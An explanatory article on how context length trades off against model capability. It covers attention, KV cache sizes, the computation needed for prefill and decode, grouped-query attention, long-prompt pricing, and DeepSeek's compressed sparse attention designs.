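# The trade-off between context length and model capability: memory, training and reasoning at a million tokens

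## How a language model reads a long input

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its context length is the amount of text it can take into account when making these predictions, including the question, any accompanying documents, the earlier conversation and the part of the answer already written. In mid-2023 a typical model could handle several thousand words. The leading models at the end of 2026 accept the equivalent of several novels. Longer inputs take more memory and computing time, and a model needs extra training to use them well. Developers could have spent the same resources on a larger or better-trained model, so extending the context may leave a model less capable than it could have been. How much less depends on how the model processes text.

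### Tokens, parameters and layers

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to Google's developer guide for its Gemini models, *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. "Cat" is one token, and a long word becomes several. Models also convert images, sound and video into tokens.

If each word is one token, the sentence "Maria dropped the cup and it broke" has seven tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of usually thousands of numbers, and passes the seven vectors through a stack of layers. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two main parts, as *Primers • Gemma 4* sets out. Self-attention updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms each vector separately.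 The layer adds each part's output to the vector that part started from, so information builds up from layer to layer, and it rescales the numbers to keep them in a steady range. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of the likely ones becomes the next token.

The numbers in the matrices that carry out these steps are the model's parameters, or weights. During training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of existing text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The parameters stay fixed after training.

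A language model may use only a small fraction of its parameters for a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer's feed-forward network consists of many smaller networks, called "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also describes shared experts, which process every token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model, gives a total of 552 billion parameters in the main network, of which 16 billion (about 3%) are active for any one token while the model writes. Meta's two Llama 4 models of April 2025 both use 17 billion parameters per token, although one has 400 billion in total and the other 109 billion, according to the programmer Simon Willison's notes on long-context models. A developer can therefore add a great deal of stored knowledge with little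 extra computation per token. This saves computation only in the feed-forward networks. The computation and memory needed for attention still grow with the input, however few experts are active.

### Attention in one sentence

When the model reaches "it" in the example, a good guess at the next word depends on what "it" refers to. Attention supplies that information. In each layer, learned matrices turn every token's vector into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of "it" encodes, roughly, what sort of earlier token is relevant at this point. The key of "cup" encodes what sort of token "cup" is, and its value holds the information that "cup" contributes if the two match. The model measures the match with a dot product: it multiplies query and key entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the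 output is the weighted average of the values. For the token at position $t$:

$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t} w_{t,j}\,v_j,\qquad w_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The sums run only over token $t$ and the tokens before it, because later tokens do not exist yet when the model is writing.

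Suppose that "it" scores 3 against "cup", 1 against "Maria" and 0 against "dropped", "the", "and" and itself. The exponentials are about 20.1 for "cup", 2.7 for "Maria" and 1 for each of the other four. Dividing each by their sum, 26.8, gives "cup" 75% of the weight, "Maria" 10% and the others just under 4% each. "It" therefore receives mostly the value of "cup", which makes "broke" a likely continuation. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so even "the" contributes a little.

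A real layer runs many such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own query matrix. Dot products alone carry no information about word order, so most models build each token's position into the queries and keys.

### The KV cache, prefill and decode

Now the model has written "broke" and must choose the next token. It needs a query for "broke" and the keys and values of all seven tokens. It has already computed the keys and values of the first six, and they haven't changed because each token draws only on the tokens before it. To avoid recomputing them, the program running the model stores them for every layer in a KV cache. It can discard old queries, since no later step uses them. In a standard Transformer, the cache grows by the same amount with every token, and the model must read all of it for each new token.

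A model therefore runs in two phases. In prefill, it reads the prompt and fills the cache. The chip can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. In January 2025, according to Willison's notes, Awni Hannun ran a small Qwen model from Alibaba on an Apple M2 Ultra chip. The model read about 340 tokens a second and wrote 31. Reading a prompt of 120,000 tokens took 350 seconds, so the user waited nearly six minutes for the first word. Data-center hardware is much faster, but prefill at maximum length can still take more than two minutes, according to the commentator aicentral in *The million token models*.

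Prefill and decode can use different amounts of the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a design in which most prompt tokens skip much of the upper half of the network, so only 8 billion parameters are active per token in prefill, half as many as in decode. The motivation is the rise of agents, which read far more than they write. An agent is a model that works through a long task by calling tools and reading the results.

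A provider can also keep the cache between requests. If a user asks ten questions about the same contract, the provider can store the contract's keys and values after the first question and skip that part of the prefill for the other nine. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million tokens of fresh input and $1 per million tokens of cached input.

### What a million tokens holds

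At Google's rate, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words. Google's developer guide *Long context* equates a million tokens with eight average-length novels, 50,000 lines of code or the transcripts of more than 200 podcast episodes. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for Claude users, puts it at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

Few people will ever type a million tokens into a chat, but video and screenshots use up tokens faster than text. Google counts video at 263 tokens per second by default, so a little over an hour of video uses a million tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that an agent recording its work as two screenshots per second, at 250 tokens each, would use a million tokens in about half an hour.

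A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, usually including its answer. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. In Google's Gemini 4, the input, the answer and any intermediate reasoning the model writes share a window of 1,048,576 tokens.

Windows reached this size quickly. Steven Johnson, who helped build Google's document tool NotebookLM, recalled that in the summer of 2022 the team could fit about 1,500 words into the window (quoted by Willison). Epoch AI's table of models starts in mid-2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 4,000 tokens and GPT-4 at 8,000, or 32,000 in a special version. Anthropic's Claude 2 offered 100,000 that July. The largest jump came in February 2024, when Google gave selected users a million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's *What is a long context window?* also mentioned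 10 million in internal research. 9to5Google's *Gemini 1.5 Pro now offers a 2M token context window for devs* (2024) reported that any developer could use two million by June 2024. OpenAI reached a million in April 2025 with GPT-4.1, and Anthropic opened a million-token version of Claude Sonnet 4 to some customers that August. By late 2026 a million is standard, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists it for all four current Claude models, including the cheapest.

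In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows were growing about 30-fold a year, but that pace has not lasted. Gemini 4 accepts half as many tokens as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in 2024. A few developers claim windows of 4 to 10 million tokens, the longest being that of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, but the most capable models have stayed near one million. Cost is at least part of the reason. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind held back the 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was too expensive to run.

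### The window and the usable context

A model's context window limits the length of its input but doesn't measure how well the model works when the window is full. Anthropic's own documentation, *Context windows*, warns that "accuracy and recall degrade" as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot. The usable context is the longest input on which a model still does a given task about as well as it does on short inputs.

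Epoch AI tried to put a number on something close to this. For each model it estimated the input length at which accuracy on two long-context benchmarks falls to 80%. The models are old by now, but the gaps are instructive:

| Model (release) | Context window, tokens | Length at 80% accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 2,000,000 | 6,900 |
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | 10,000,000 | 460 |
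| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 1,000,000 | 2,400 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 1,000,000 | 877,000 |

The model with the largest window has the shortest usable length here, and OpenAI's o3, with the smallest window, comes second. However, the figures are good for little more than orders of magnitude. A fixed threshold of 80% gives a low value to a model that does poorly on the task even with short inputs, which is presumably why one small model in the full table has a value of 30 tokens. The estimates are also noisy: two entries for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by a factor of nine.

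Usable context also depends on the task. Google reports that a Gemini model can find a single fact in a long input with up to 99% accuracy, but that accuracy is lower when there are several facts to find. Both are retrieval tasks, in which the answer is written somewhere in the text. A model that does well at them may fail to draw a conclusion from scattered passages in a much shorter input.

### Two kinds of compression

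A model can get a fact from its weights, which Anthropic calls parametric memory, or from its context. Each involves a kind of compression, and discussions of the trade-off easily confuse the two.

Training compresses a body of data into the model's weights. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, about 80 for each parameter in its main network. The weights cannot hold a copy of all that data, so they keep regularities and often-repeated facts and lose much of the rest. The developer pays for training once, and every user benefits.

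The other compression happens each time the model reads an input and turns the text into a working memory. Standard attention hardly compresses the text, because its cache keeps separate entries for every token. These entries take up far more room than the text itself. Even the heavily reduced cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token, and a token is about four characters of English. Designers who want to offer long contexts at a reasonable price have to shrink this memory. But when the question comes after the document, as Google advises for long prompts, the model has to store the document before it has any information about which details will matter. Compression during training doesn't have this difficulty.

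To some extent, a model's context and its weights can substitute for each other as memory. According to Google's guide, Gemini 1.5 was given a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences of Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. With only these materials in its context, it translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. If context length and the quality of the weights draw on the same resources, a developer might therefore accept weaker weights in exchange for a longer context, or the reverse.

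Longer context might come at the expense of capability in four ways. The weights and KV cache share the same hardware at run time, so a longer context leaves less room for the model. Long inputs also need their own training, which uses part of the training budget. A model may learn less about the world when it trains on longer stretches of text. Finally, even with fixed weights and enough memory, a model may reason worse about the same facts when more text surrounds them.

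## How weights and context compete for memory and computation

While a model runs, its weights share the chips' fast memory with the KV caches of all the users it serves. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 GB of this memory, and providers link several chips to run one large model. The computation for each token also depends partly on the number of parameters and partly on the length of the context.

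Two Meta models from 2023, Llama 1 65B and Llama 2 70B, make good examples because their designs are public and simple. Newer models have far smaller caches. Both Llama models accepted at most a few thousand tokens, so the figures for longer contexts show what the same designs would need.

### The size of the cache

In every layer, each token leaves a key and a value for each key-value head, meaning each head that has keys and values of its own. The cache for one token therefore takes

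$$\text{bytes per token}=L\times 2\times n_{kv}\times d_h\times b$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads, $d_h$ the head dimension (the number of entries in one key or value) and $b$ the number of bytes per entry. The 2 counts the key and the value.

The three.dev engineering article *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) applies the formula to Llama 1 65B. The model has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Each head stores a key and a value, both with 128 entries of 2 bytes. The total is 2,621,440 bytes, or about 2.6 MB, per token.

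At this rate the cache for a million tokens takes 2.6 TB, the memory of 33 H100s. The model's 65 billion weights take only 130 GB at 2 bytes each, so the cache becomes larger than the model at about 50,000 tokens.

### Grouped-query attention

The number of key-value heads is the easiest of these factors to reduce. In the original Transformer, every head has its own queries, keys and values. *GQA* (2023), a paper from Google Research, describes grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. Each query head still computes its own attention weights, so the heads in a group can attend to different tokens, but they all use the same stored keys and values. This design falls between the original and the earlier multi-query attention, in which all the query heads in a layer share one key head and one value head.

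Developers don't have to train such a model from scratch. To convert an existing model to multi-query attention, the Google researchers averaged the matrices that produce each head's keys and did the same for the values. They then continued training for a small fraction of the original number of steps so the model could adapt. Averaging worked better than keeping one head's matrices or starting from random ones.

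Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and 64 query heads, like the older Llama, but each group of eight query heads shares one set of keys and values. With only 8 key-value heads, the cache shrinks to 80 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes (328 KB) per token. A million tokens take 328 GB instead of 2.6 TB.

Sharing key-value heads does reduce quality somewhat. In *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models with many combinations of query heads and key-value heads and compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. More heads of either type lowered the loss, with diminishing returns, but an extra query head helped more than an extra key-value head. They tentatively suggest that this is because query heads let a model track more kinds of relationship between tokens, which matters more than the extra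 information about each token that key-value heads let it store. If so, grouped-query attention saves memory by cutting the type of head that contributes less to quality.

### How many users fit on a server

Llama 2 70B has 140 GB of weights at 16 bits. The key-value cache for one user's text reaches the same size at about 427,000 tokens, and beyond that length it takes up most of the memory in use.

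A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory. The weights take 140 GB, leaving 500 GB for caches, ignoring the working space a real system also needs. A million-token cache takes 328 GB, so the server has room for one user at that length or 46 users with 32,768 tokens each.

Sharing a server saves time as well as space. At each decode step, the chips must read all the weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore process many users' requests in a batch. The chips read the weights once to generate one token for every user, so each user accounts for only a small part of the reading time. But every user has a different cache, and the chips must read each one in full. The table shows the effect for Llama 2 70B on the 640 GB server.

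| Context per user, tokens | Cache per user | Users at once | Memory read per token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2.7 GB | 186 | 3.4 GB |
| 32,768 | 10.7 GB | 46 | 14 GB |
| 131,072 | 43 GB | 11 | 56 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 1 | 468 GB |

Lengthening the context about 30-fold, from 32,768 tokens to a million, increases the memory traffic per written token about 34-fold. A user with a million-token context needs the whole server. Even then, the model has to read 468 GB for each token it writes, compared with 140 GB when the context is almost empty, so it writes at about 30% of the speed.

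The cache also limits the size of the model. With 328 GB set aside for one user's million tokens, the server has room for at most 156 billion parameters at 16 bits. This assumes that a larger model's cache is no bigger, but larger models usually have more layers and therefore bigger caches. Two users with a million tokens each would need 655 GB for their caches, leaving no room for weights. The provider can add more chips, but then each user's share of the hardware costs more.

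Small models have the same problem. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, released in January 2025, needs at least 320 GB of graphics memory to process a million tokens, according to the instructions that Willison reproduced. That is more than ten times the memory its weights occupy, which is about 28 GB at 16 bits.

### The computation for each new token

Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations. Attention adds work for every earlier token. Let $d$ be the width of the model, the number of entries in a token's vector. In each layer, comparing the new token's queries with one earlier token's keys takes about $d$ multiplications and $d$ additions over all heads together. Adding that token's values to the weighted average takes the same again. With $T$ tokens in the context and $L$ layers, the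 total is

$$C(T)\approx 2N+4LTd$$

Chen and colleagues use the same formula but replace $d$ with the number of query heads times the head dimension, which is equal to $d$ in most models. The number of key-value heads doesn't appear in the formula. Grouped-query attention makes Llama 2's cache eight times smaller, but all 64 query heads still compare their queries with every earlier token, so the number of operations stays the same.

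The length at which attention costs as much as the parameters follows from the shape of a standard Transformer. A layer has about $4d^2$ parameters in the matrices for queries, keys, values and output, and about $8d^2$ in the feed-forward network. The whole model then has $N\approx 12Ld^2$, and the two parts of the cost are equal when

$$4LTd=24Ld^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=6d$$

Llama 2 70B has a width of 8,192, which implies that attention and the weights take equal computation at about 49,000 tokens of context. Using the model's actual parameter count gives 53,000. At a million tokens, attention takes about 2.6 trillion operations for each new token, about 19 times the 140 billion that the weights take.

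Wider models reach this point later, because parameter computation grows with the square of the width, while attention computation grows only in proportion to it. Mixture-of-experts models reach it earlier, because $N$ in this formula counts only the active parameters. If such a design cut the 70B model's active parameters to a quarter, attention would overtake them at about 13,000 tokens. The server still has to store every expert, so although a mixture-of-experts model needs little computation at short lengths, its weights take up a lot of memory that caches could use.

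During decode, the chips spend most of their time reading memory, so the number of operations is a poor predictor of waiting time. For the single user with a million tokens, arithmetic is 19 times what it would be with an empty context and memory traffic is 3.3 times, and the real slowdown is closer to the memory figure. Arithmetic matters much more in prefill.

### Why prefill grows with the square of the length

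During prefill, the chips process many prompt tokens at once, so they spend little time waiting for memory. The user's wait for the first word therefore depends mostly on the amount of arithmetic.

A token near the start of the prompt has few tokens before it, and one near the end has almost the whole prompt. On average, a token in a prompt of $T$ tokens looks back at half of them. Its attention therefore costs $2LTd$ operations on average, half as much as for a token at the end. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives the work for the whole prompt:

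$$C_{\text{prefill}}\approx 2NT+2LdT^2$$

Doubling the prompt length doubles the computation done with the weights but quadruples the computation for attention, because there are twice as many tokens and each attends to twice as many earlier tokens on average.

For Llama 2 70B, processing a 10,000-token prompt takes about 1.5 quadrillion operations, 9% of them for attention. At 100,000 tokens the total is 27 quadrillion, about half of it for attention. At a million tokens it is 1,450 quadrillion, 90% of it for attention. Going from 100,000 to a million tokens therefore multiplies the work by 54. Eight H100s running at their combined peak rate of about 8 quadrillion operations a second would need three minutes to process the million-token prompt, and real systems take longer because they don't reach that rate.

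Memory during prefill also used to grow with the square of the length. Until 2022, standard code computed the attention scores for all pairs of tokens in a layer and held the whole table in memory. For Llama 1 65B and a million tokens, three.dev puts the total at 130.5 TB, of which only 2.5 TB is the cache (2.5 rather than 2.6 because the article uses binary units). A method called FlashAttention removed the table by computing the scores in small blocks and discarding each block after use. Prefill at a million tokens is therefore no longer impossible for lack of memory, but it is still slow and expensive because the chips do the same arithmetic.

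A provider can shorten the wait by splitting one prompt across more chips, but those chips can't serve anyone else in the meantime. A prompt of a million tokens takes more than 900 times as much computation as a prompt of 10,000 tokens, although it has only 100 times as many tokens.

### Designing a model for a given length

Chen and colleagues found experimental evidence that a model built for long contexts should be larger, even though a smaller one would leave more room for the cache. They asked which combination of parameters, query heads and key-value heads reaches a given loss with the least memory and computation at run time when the context length is known in advance.

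Most developers choose the number of attention heads so that this number times the head dimension equals the model's width. Chen and colleagues call this an arbitrary choice inherited from the original Transformer, and they dropped it. A designer can then use fewer heads, which reduces the memory and computation that attention needs, and use the freed resources for a larger model.

Training every combination at every length would have cost too much, so the team took a shortcut. They selected 21 combinations of heads and, for each, trained a series of models with 3 million to 1.2 billion parameters on inputs of 8,000 tokens. To each series they fitted a curve

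$$\text{loss}=\left(\frac{a}{N}\right)^{b}+E$$

where $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The curve shows how many parameters each combination needs to reach a target loss. From there, the formulas for memory and computation give the running cost at any length, and the cheapest combination wins. This works only if the ranking at 8,000 tokens holds for longer inputs. The team checked, and beyond 8,000 tokens the relative differences in loss between models shifted by less than 1%.

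The main comparison is at a context length of 128,000 tokens. The conventional model follows the design of Meta's Llama 3 and has 1.2 billion parameters, 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. A model with 1.8 billion parameters, but only 8 query heads and one key-value head, reaches the same loss with 50.8% less memory and 57.8% fewer operations. In a test on one chip, the larger model processed about 20,600 tokens a second, compared with 12,900 for the conventional model.

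A developer can also keep the resources needed to run the model fixed and use the gain to improve quality. With the same resources as the conventional model, the design with 8 query heads and one key-value head lowers the loss by 0.117. Enlarging the conventional model from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters lowers it by 0.167. By this measure, a designer who ignores context length gives up about 70% of the improvement from tripling the model's size.

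The best number of attention heads depends on the context length and the target loss. For a loss of 2.6, about the level of the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the conventional design of 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads needs the least memory and computation at 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the best design has 8 query heads and 1 key-value head. For a loss of 2.35, which takes a model of around 8 billion parameters, the best design at 128,000 tokens has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. The weights of a larger model account for a larger share of its memory and computation, so there is less to gain from using fewer heads.

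The finding may still matter for large models at a million tokens. By the rule of six times the width, the experiment's 128,000 tokens are about ten times the crossing point of the small conventional model, which is 2,048 wide. For Llama 2 70B, a million tokens is about 20 times the crossing point. Attention would take up an even larger share of its computation than in the experiment, so it probably has at least as much to gain from a different balance. The researchers didn't test this, and they say the results may not hold at larger scale.

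A greater weakness is that two models with equal loss may not be equally good at using a long input. Most tokens are predictable from the text just before them, so average loss is a poor measure of whether a model can find something 100,000 tokens back. The team tested this by hiding a piece of information in a long text and asking for it. With inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, the model with fewer heads succeeded 96.9% of the time and the conventional one 90.9%. At 128,000 tokens, the rates were 6.7% and 5.2%. The model with fewer heads did no worse, but both failed so often at 128,000 tokens that the comparison can hardly show how much having fewer heads would hurt a model that handles long inputs well.

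### What providers charge for long prompts

For several years, price lists reflected the extra cost of long inputs. In May 2024, Willison noted that Google charged $3.50 per million input tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and $7 for prompts of more than 128,000 tokens. Anthropic introduced a similar surcharge in August 2025 with the million-token version of Claude Sonnet 4. If a request exceeded 200,000 input tokens, the higher rate applied to every token in it.

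Anthropic dropped the surcharge on March 13, 2026. Its announcement, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, extended the standard price for short requests to the full window, which halved the input price of long prompts for Sonnet. Customers' full normal rate limits also applied to long requests, with no separate limit. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, the same policy covers all later Claude models.

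The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, with input before output. The prices for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and the two newer Gemini models are from autumn 2026.

| Model | Surcharge above, input tokens | Standard price | Price of long requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 200,000 | 1.25 / 10 | 2.50 / 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August 2025) | 200,000 | 3 / 15 | 6 / 22.50 |
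| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200,000 | 2 / 12 | 4 / 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 272,000 | 10 / 50 | 20 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | none | 4 / 20 | 4 / 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | none | 4 / 20 | 4 / 20 |

OpenAI still adds a surcharge for long prompts, and it applies to the whole request. A prompt of 272,000 new tokens costs $2.72 on GPT-6 Astra, and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same standard price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but without the surcharge, so a prompt of 900,000 new tokens costs $9 from Anthropic and $18 from OpenAI.

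Google charges the same rate at any prompt length for its newest models. Google Cloud's price list has separate columns for long prompts in the Gemini 3 family but none for Gemini 4, and Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) confirms the single rate for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's input price has been $4 since December 1, following a half-price promotion. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs that much only above 200,000 tokens, so users of short prompts who switch to the newer Argon pay the old long-prompt price for input.

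These prices are only loose evidence of what long inputs cost to process. Every surcharge in the table, across three companies, doubles the input price and raises the output price by half. OpenAI applies the same multipliers to GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, whose input costs a hundredth as much as Astra's. The multipliers look more like an industry convention, since real costs would be unlikely to match so closely across different designs and would rise smoothly with length instead of jumping at a round number.

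Charges for keeping a cache between requests are more closely tied to memory. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to process a prompt and keep its cache for five minutes, and twice the normal price to keep it for an hour. Google charges $4.50 an hour to keep a million tokens cached for Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than the $4 it charges to process them initially. For the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, it charges $0.50 an hour, rising to $1 in January 2027.

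Anthropic charges the same price per token for a 900,000-token prompt as for a 9,000-token one, which is hard to reconcile with standard attention. If Llama 2 70B could process the longer prompt, each token would take nearly nine times as much computation in prefill as a token in the shorter one. Either Anthropic's models process long inputs with much less computation than this design would need, or customers with short prompts help pay for those with long ones. Anthropic doesn't publish the architecture of its models, so outsiders can't tell how much each explanation accounts for the flat price.

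## Compressing the stored context and reading only part of it

DeepSeek, unlike Anthropic, publishes its designs, which show how a model can process a million tokens with a small fraction of the computation and memory that standard attention needs. A model can store less for each token, which leaves more memory for weights and other users. It can also read fewer of the stored entries for each new token, which saves computation and memory traffic. *LeanSparse* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading less doesn't reduce storage, because a later token may need an entry that an earlier one skipped. DeepSeek's recent models therefore compress the stored entries and also read only some of them.

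### Latent vectors, fewer bits and sparse attention

Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one stored key and value. Multi-head latent attention goes further by storing one short vector, called the latent, per token in each layer. All the heads derive their keys and values from this vector through learned matrices. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025, works this way. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, put the cache of such a model at 83.9 GiB for 1,048,576 tokens, or about 86 KB per token. This is roughly a quarter of what Llama 2 70B needs.

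Storing each number with fewer bits also shrinks the cache. A number takes half as much space at 8 bits as at 16, but it is less precise, and at 4 bits it can have only 16 different values. To reduce the rounding error, low-precision formats give each small group of numbers a common scale. DeepSeek also rounds the numbers during part of training so that the weights adapt to it. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of each cache entry at 8 bits and the part that encodes position at 16, which nearly halves the cache compared with using 16 bits throughout.

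V3.2 also reads only part of the stored context, using a method called DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small network in each layer, the indexer, scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 0.2% of a million-token context. Each of the 61 layers makes its own selection, according to *LatentIndex* (2026).

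Scoring a token takes much less compute than attending to it fully, but the indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its work grows with the context. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that at about a million tokens the indexer takes up to 90% of a layer's attention time.

### How DeepSeek-V4 pools and selects

DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, shortens the list that the indexer searches. The Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters and 61 layers, and the Flash version has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. Most layers alternate between two kinds of attention. Compressed sparse attention pools every 4 tokens into one entry and reads a selection of the entries, while heavily compressed attention pools every 128 tokens and reads all the entries.

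Pooling is a weighted average with learned weights. The heavily compressed layers have the simpler version. Learned matrices turn the vector of each token $j$ into a content vector $c_j$ of 512 numbers and a score vector $z_j$ of the same length. The entry for a group of tokens $G_i$ is

$$\bar c_i=\sum_{j\in G_i}s_j\odot c_j,\qquad s_j=\frac{\exp(z_j+b_j)}{\sum_{u\in G_i}\exp(z_u+b_u)}$$

The bias $b_j$ is also learned and depends only on the token's place in the group. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The softmax is also applied entry by entry, so each of the 512 numbers has its own set of weights. Suppose the group were just "Maria dropped the cup" and the scores for one of the numbers, including the bias, were 1, 0, 0 and 2. The weights for that number would then be 61% for "cup", 22% for "Maria" and 8% for each of the other two words. For another of the 512 numbers,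 "dropped" might have most of the weight.

In the layers that pool 4 tokens, each entry draws on 8: the four in its own group and the four before them. The two halves have separate matrices, marked $a$ and $b$, and one softmax runs over all eight tokens:

$$\bar c_i=\sum_{j\in G_i}s^a_j\odot c^a_j+\sum_{j\in G_{i-1}}s^b_j\odot c^b_j$$

Each token contributes to two entries because the entries overlap, but a new entry still starts only every four tokens, so the list is a quarter as long as the text. In both kinds of layer, each pooled entry serves as both key and value, which halves the storage again, and all the heads in the layer share it.

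The indexer works on the 4-token entries. The same kind of pooling gives each entry $s$ a shorter key $\kappa_s$ of 128 numbers. For the current token $t$, the indexer computes 64 queries $q_{t,h}$ and a weight $w_{t,h}$ for each, and scores the entry by

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{h=1}^{64}w_{t,h}\,\max(0,\;q_{t,h}\cdot\kappa_s)$$

Each query can respond to a different kind of relevance, and the weights set how much each kind counts for the current token. Negative matches count as zero. The layer keeps the 512 highest-scoring entries in Flash and 1,024 in Pro, and runs ordinary attention over them.

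Each of these layers also reads the 128 most recent tokens without pooling. A token may not read a pooled entry until the group is complete, because the entry would contain information from later tokens. vLLM's developers explain that without the 128-token window, the 100th token of a text would have no earlier text to read in a heavily compressed layer. Recent tokens also tend to matter most for predicting the next one.

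### A million tokens in DeepSeek-V4-Pro

With a context of 1,048,576 tokens, pooling by four leaves 262,144 entries. Pro's indexer scores all of them, and the attention reads 1,024, or one in 256. Pooling by 128 leaves 8,192 entries, and the attention reads all of them. Every layer also reads the 128 most recent tokens. Pro has 30 layers that pool by four and 31 that pool by 128, so for each new token it reads about 292,000 entries in total. Standard attention would read about 64 million.

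V3.2 would read only 125,000 entries, fewer than half as many as Pro, and it has fewer active parameters. Yet *DeepSeek-V4* puts Pro's computation per token at this length at 27% of V3.2's. The saving must come mainly from the indexer. For every new token, V3.2 scores a million tokens in each of 61 layers, for a total of 64 million scores. Pro scores 262,144 entries in each of 30 layers, for a total of 7.9 million, and it computes them in 4-bit arithmetic, which takes less compute.

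Pro's cache is 10% the size of V3.2's. The layers that pool by four take up nearly all of it. At 16 bits, the 31 heavily compressed layers need about 250 of the 9,850 bytes per token. Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computation and 7% of its cache.

*FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured cache size of 3.73 GB for Flash at a million tokens. Flash's weights take roughly 150 GB, since most are stored in 4 bits. By the rough count used for Llama 2 70B, a 640 GB server has room for more than 100 Flash users with a million tokens each, compared with one Llama user.

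### Sharing one cache among many layers

Once computation is cheap, storing and moving the caches becomes the main constraint, especially for agents, which return to the same long history again and again. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, therefore cuts the cache to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. The largest change is that layers share entries. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* assigns each layer with long-range attention to one of three modes:

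- **Full:** the layer makes its own entries and indexer keys, and selects the entries to read.
- **Reindex:** the layer takes over the entries and indexer keys of an earlier layer, but scores them with its own indexer queries and makes a new selection.
- **Reuse:** the layer takes over both the entries and the selection, so it has no scoring to do.

In all three modes, the layer computes its own attention queries and its own window of 128 recent tokens. The selection always contains 512 entries.

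| Layers | Tokens pooled per entry | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no long-range entries | recent window only |
| 3–20 | 2 | three groups of six: one Full, five Reuse |
| 21–24 | 1 | one Full, three Reuse |
| 25–40 | 1 | four groups of four: one Reindex, three Reuse |

Only four of the 40 layers store long-range entries. DeepSeek used part of the storage this saves to pool fewer tokens into each entry. The lower half of the network pools two tokens per entry, the upper half doesn't pool at all, and DeepSeek removed the layers that pooled 128 tokens.

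The new model also stores the long-range entries at 4 bits, but it keeps the window at 8 bits because the window proved sensitive to rounding. The figure of 890 bytes follows from these settings. An entry has 512 numbers at 4 bits, plus one byte of scale for every 16 numbers, which makes 288 bytes. An indexer key takes another 68 bytes, so an entry and its key take 356 bytes together. Three layers store one pair for every two tokens, or 178 bytes per token, and one layer stores a pair for every token, so the total is 3 × 178 + 356 = 890 bytes per token.

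The indexers also have less to search. In the upper half, the Full layer scores the whole context. Besides making its own selection, it picks up to 2,048 blocks of 8 neighboring positions, and the four Reindex layers score only those candidates, at most 16,384 positions. Only four layers in the network scan the full context. When the context grows 256-fold, from 4,000 tokens to a million, the computation per generated token rises by only a quarter. For Llama 2 70B, it would rise about 19-fold.

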